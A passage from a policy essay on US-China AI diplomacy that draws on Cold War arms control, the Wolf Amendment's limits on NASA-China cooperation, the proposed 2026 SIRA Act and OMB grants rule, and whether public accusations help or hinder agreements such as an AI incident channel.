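On March 8, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" before an audience of evangelical Christians in Florida. Few accusations between Washington and Beijing over AI have been as sweeping. American and Soviet negotiators were then discussing nuclear weapons in Geneva, and they kept talking for more than eight months after the speech. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles that November because new American missiles, which threatened Soviet territory, had begun to arrive in Western Europe.

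Even with those talks suspended, the two governments agreed in July 1984 to add fax machines to their hotline. This is probably the closest precedent for the AI incident channel. Both countries benefit from a hotline however much they dislike each other, and neither has to give up any weapons to set one up.

Negotiators returned to Geneva in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, and inspectors from each country visited the other's bases. Kydd sees Gorbachev's acceptance of unequal cuts as a credible sign that he did not plan to attack, because a leader preparing to attack would have wanted the missiles. In Moscow in 1988, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still thought the Soviet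 Union was an evil empire, and Reagan said he had been talking about another time.

Harsh words may still have been dangerous. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how serious the alarm was. Reagan was disturbed by reports of Soviet fear and took a milder tone in public from January 1984. If his earlier speeches contributed to that fear, the main harm was a greater risk that the Soviets would misread an exercise. An AI incident channel should reduce the same kind of risk.

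The Cold War precedent is only partly encouraging. Satellites could count missile sites and inspectors could watch workers cut up a missile, but a government that agreed to delete an AI model could keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending that the Soviet economy could not sustain, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing now regards AI as a burden.

### How suspicion became law in space

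Reagan's speech had not stopped arms control, but in 2011 Congress restricted space cooperation with China. Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, distrusted China because of espionage, its military's role in space and its treatment of dissidents. His amendment to a spending law barred NASA and the White House science office from using their funds for bilateral projects with China without specific permission. Congress has renewed it every year. To make an exception, NASA must certify to Congress that a project carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will not involve officials the US government has linked to human rights abuses.

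NASA sometimes applied the amendment more widely than Congress required. In 2013 a NASA centre turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets, and several American astronomers said they would boycott it. Wolf himself wrote that the law did not cover the conference, and NASA reversed the decision.

Engineers can evidently still cooperate in narrow ways to prevent accidents under a legal ban. NASA and its Chinese counterpart exchanged data in 2021 to keep their spacecraft from colliding around Mars. In October 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had, for the first time, contacted NASA to warn of a possible collision between satellites and had offered to move its own. But it took fourteen years after the amendment to reach this fairly simple exchange of messages, and NASA needed special clearance for work that it might otherwise have treated as routine.

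The amendment did not stop China from building a space station and bringing back rock from the far side of the Moon. Nobody can say how many joint projects it prevented, because China and NASA had done little together before 2011 and might have cooperated little anyway, and because projects that officials never propose leave no record. According to an analysis quoted in Clare Zhang's *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (2026), the paperwork "heavily discourages NASA leadership" from proposing joint projects, however useful.

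### The SIRA Act

In May 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Senator Jim Banks proposed a law that would extend similar suspicions to nearly all American research. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or SIRA Act, would forbid anyone to use federal research money to collaborate with an organisation on a US restricted list, or with "an individual associated with such an entity". The bill names fourteen lists, including the Entity List, and lets the president and three cabinet secretaries add others. Collaboration includes co-writing a paper, sharing data and jointly supervising a student.

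The bill does not mention AI, but it would affect AI safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped to convene the 2024 meeting on red lines. A year later, the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, citing military uses of its work. Under the bill, an American professor with a federal grant to study deceptive models could not use it to write a paper with an academy researcher on how to detect deception. She could still attend a privately funded meeting with the same person, since the ban covers only federally funded work.

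But she might decide not to go. The bill does not define "associated", which could mean a current employee or somebody who once gave a lecture there. Universities that depend on federal money have good reason to choose the wider reading. The Pentagon already applies a similar ban to its grants for basic research, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that audits of 30 universities had led to more than 80 actions to end foreign relationships. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that some were "precautionary terminations" involving organisations that the relevant Pentagon list did not name. This resembles what happened at NASA's conference, except that the universities cut the ties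 themselves.

According to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026), Moolenaar also asked the Pentagon in October to add 58 Chinese universities and 62 laboratories to the lists. Each addition would widen the SIRA Act's ban without another vote in Congress.

A separate proposal from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would go further. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), published on May 29, cites the Wolf Amendment as an example, but Zhang points out that it would restrict many more kinds of collaboration.

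| | Wolf Amendment | SIRA Act | OMB's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money affected | NASA and the White House science office | All federal research awards | Federal grants and similar awards |
| Partners affected | China | Organisations on US restricted lists, and people associated with them | Foreign adversaries and other countries under various restrictions |
| Projects with many countries | Allowed | No exemption if a listed partner takes part | Restricted |
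| Exceptions | NASA certifies to Congress that the project is safe | An agency head grants a waiver and tells Congress within 30 days | A law or a political appointee allows it |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Proposed | Blocked by Congress until December 11 |

Critics told OMB that its proposed grants rule could force federally funded Americans to leave a large consortium if it included a single Chinese researcher. This would matter for AI because testing methods often come from projects with contributors in many countries. OMB received nearly 500,000 comments, and the *Washington Post* found that at least 88 percent of a sample of 50,000 opposed the rule, according to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026). Many objected to giving political appointees more control over research, so the figure does not measure support for working with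 China. The National Science Foundation has dropped the provisions that depended only on OMB's proposal, but other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their own policies, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal by an association of biologists.

#### Why the sponsors want it

The sponsors have some evidence for their suspicions. In October Moolenaar's committee released over 700 pages of investigators' records from the National Science Foundation. The records describe researchers who concealed Chinese appointments, payments and membership of recruitment programmes, sometimes for years and across several grants, according to the House Select Committee on China's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). The PLA's contracts with civilian universities also give Washington a reason to care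 who receives publicly funded work. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) quotes Banks as saying that the Communist Party should "not get a single dime", directly or indirectly.

These records are a good argument for punishing concealment but a weaker one for banning openly declared work. Investigators collected cases of misconduct, so the files cannot show how often honest collaboration leads to harm. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that an overly broad law would discourage "legitimate, nonsensitive research" and hurt American innovation, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), which draws on the American journal *Science*.

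The waiver could in principle protect AI safety research, because an agency head may allow a project that is essential to a clear scientific or security purpose and needs the Chinese partner. But the agency head would have to approve a named Chinese organisation and report the decision to Congress, where members had just called such work funding the enemy. The political risk of working with China would therefore remain, and it would fall on one official.

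People's Daily listed the SIRA Act among attempts to discredit Chinese AI and quoted Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, who said that misuse of the idea of security had severely damaged trust. The newspaper did not mention the cases of concealment.

Congress may not pass the SIRA Act. In 2025 it removed a broader predecessor from the annual defence bill after universities and scientists objected. As of June, the SIRA Act had six Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones, according to AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026). Moolenaar offered the text that month as an amendment to the next defence bill, according to NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*, and in October he was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January.

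### The case for accusing

Governments also need accurate accusations, because an agreement is worth little if neither side can say that the other has broken it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in violation of a 1972 treaty on missile defences. Moscow denied this for years. Washington kept raising the issue and refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until it was settled. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was an open violation, and Moscow agreed to take it down. The accusation succeeded because it concerned a particular building that satellites could photograph, and a treaty defined what was allowed.

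Washington's accusations about hacking had a similar effect on Beijing for a time. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five named Chinese officers with stealing American companies' secrets, and Beijing immediately suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. Sixteen months later, after the Obama administration had threatened sanctions, Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014. China's military was reorganising at the time, which may explain part of the fall, and American officials later accused Beijing of going back on its word. But an agreement probably would not have come without the charges.

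The distillation advisory of September 2026 only partly meets this standard. It is specific, but it lacks public proof, and no agreement defines what the companies may not do. Washington's vague complaint in Geneva about misuse and Beijing's talk of hegemony hardly meet it. Such accusations do political damage and give negotiators nothing specific to discuss.

Another objection to blaming the accusations is that the two governments mainly disagree about interests. If a government in the worked example gained 4 instead of 2 when only its rival cooperated, holding back would be worth 4*p*. Cooperating would then be better only if *p* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government that trusted its rival completely would take advantage of it, so more courteous language would not make it cooperate.

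A joint slowdown in AI development may be close to this case. If only one of the United States and China slowed down, the other might gain a lasting military and economic lead. In the October discussion at Brookings, James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, answered "no" when asked whether arms control was a suitable model for AI at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need, and he thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

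Warnings about accidents look more like the original example, because runaway agents could harm both countries. The governments' interests largely align here, so a modest political disadvantage could decide whether they cooperate. Accusations are therefore likely to do the most harm to the simplest forms of cooperation, and the least to ambitious ones that conflicting interests already block.

Language can also change what governments think their interests are. When Bessent said there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won at AI, he described the prize as unlimited. An official who believes that will value a lead at 4 or more, and may see even an honest warning about an accident as help for the enemy. Beijing encourages the same belief when it describes the chip controls as an attempt to keep China down for good. Both claims make it more tempting to break a promise, though neither is much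 evidence of whether the rival would keep one.
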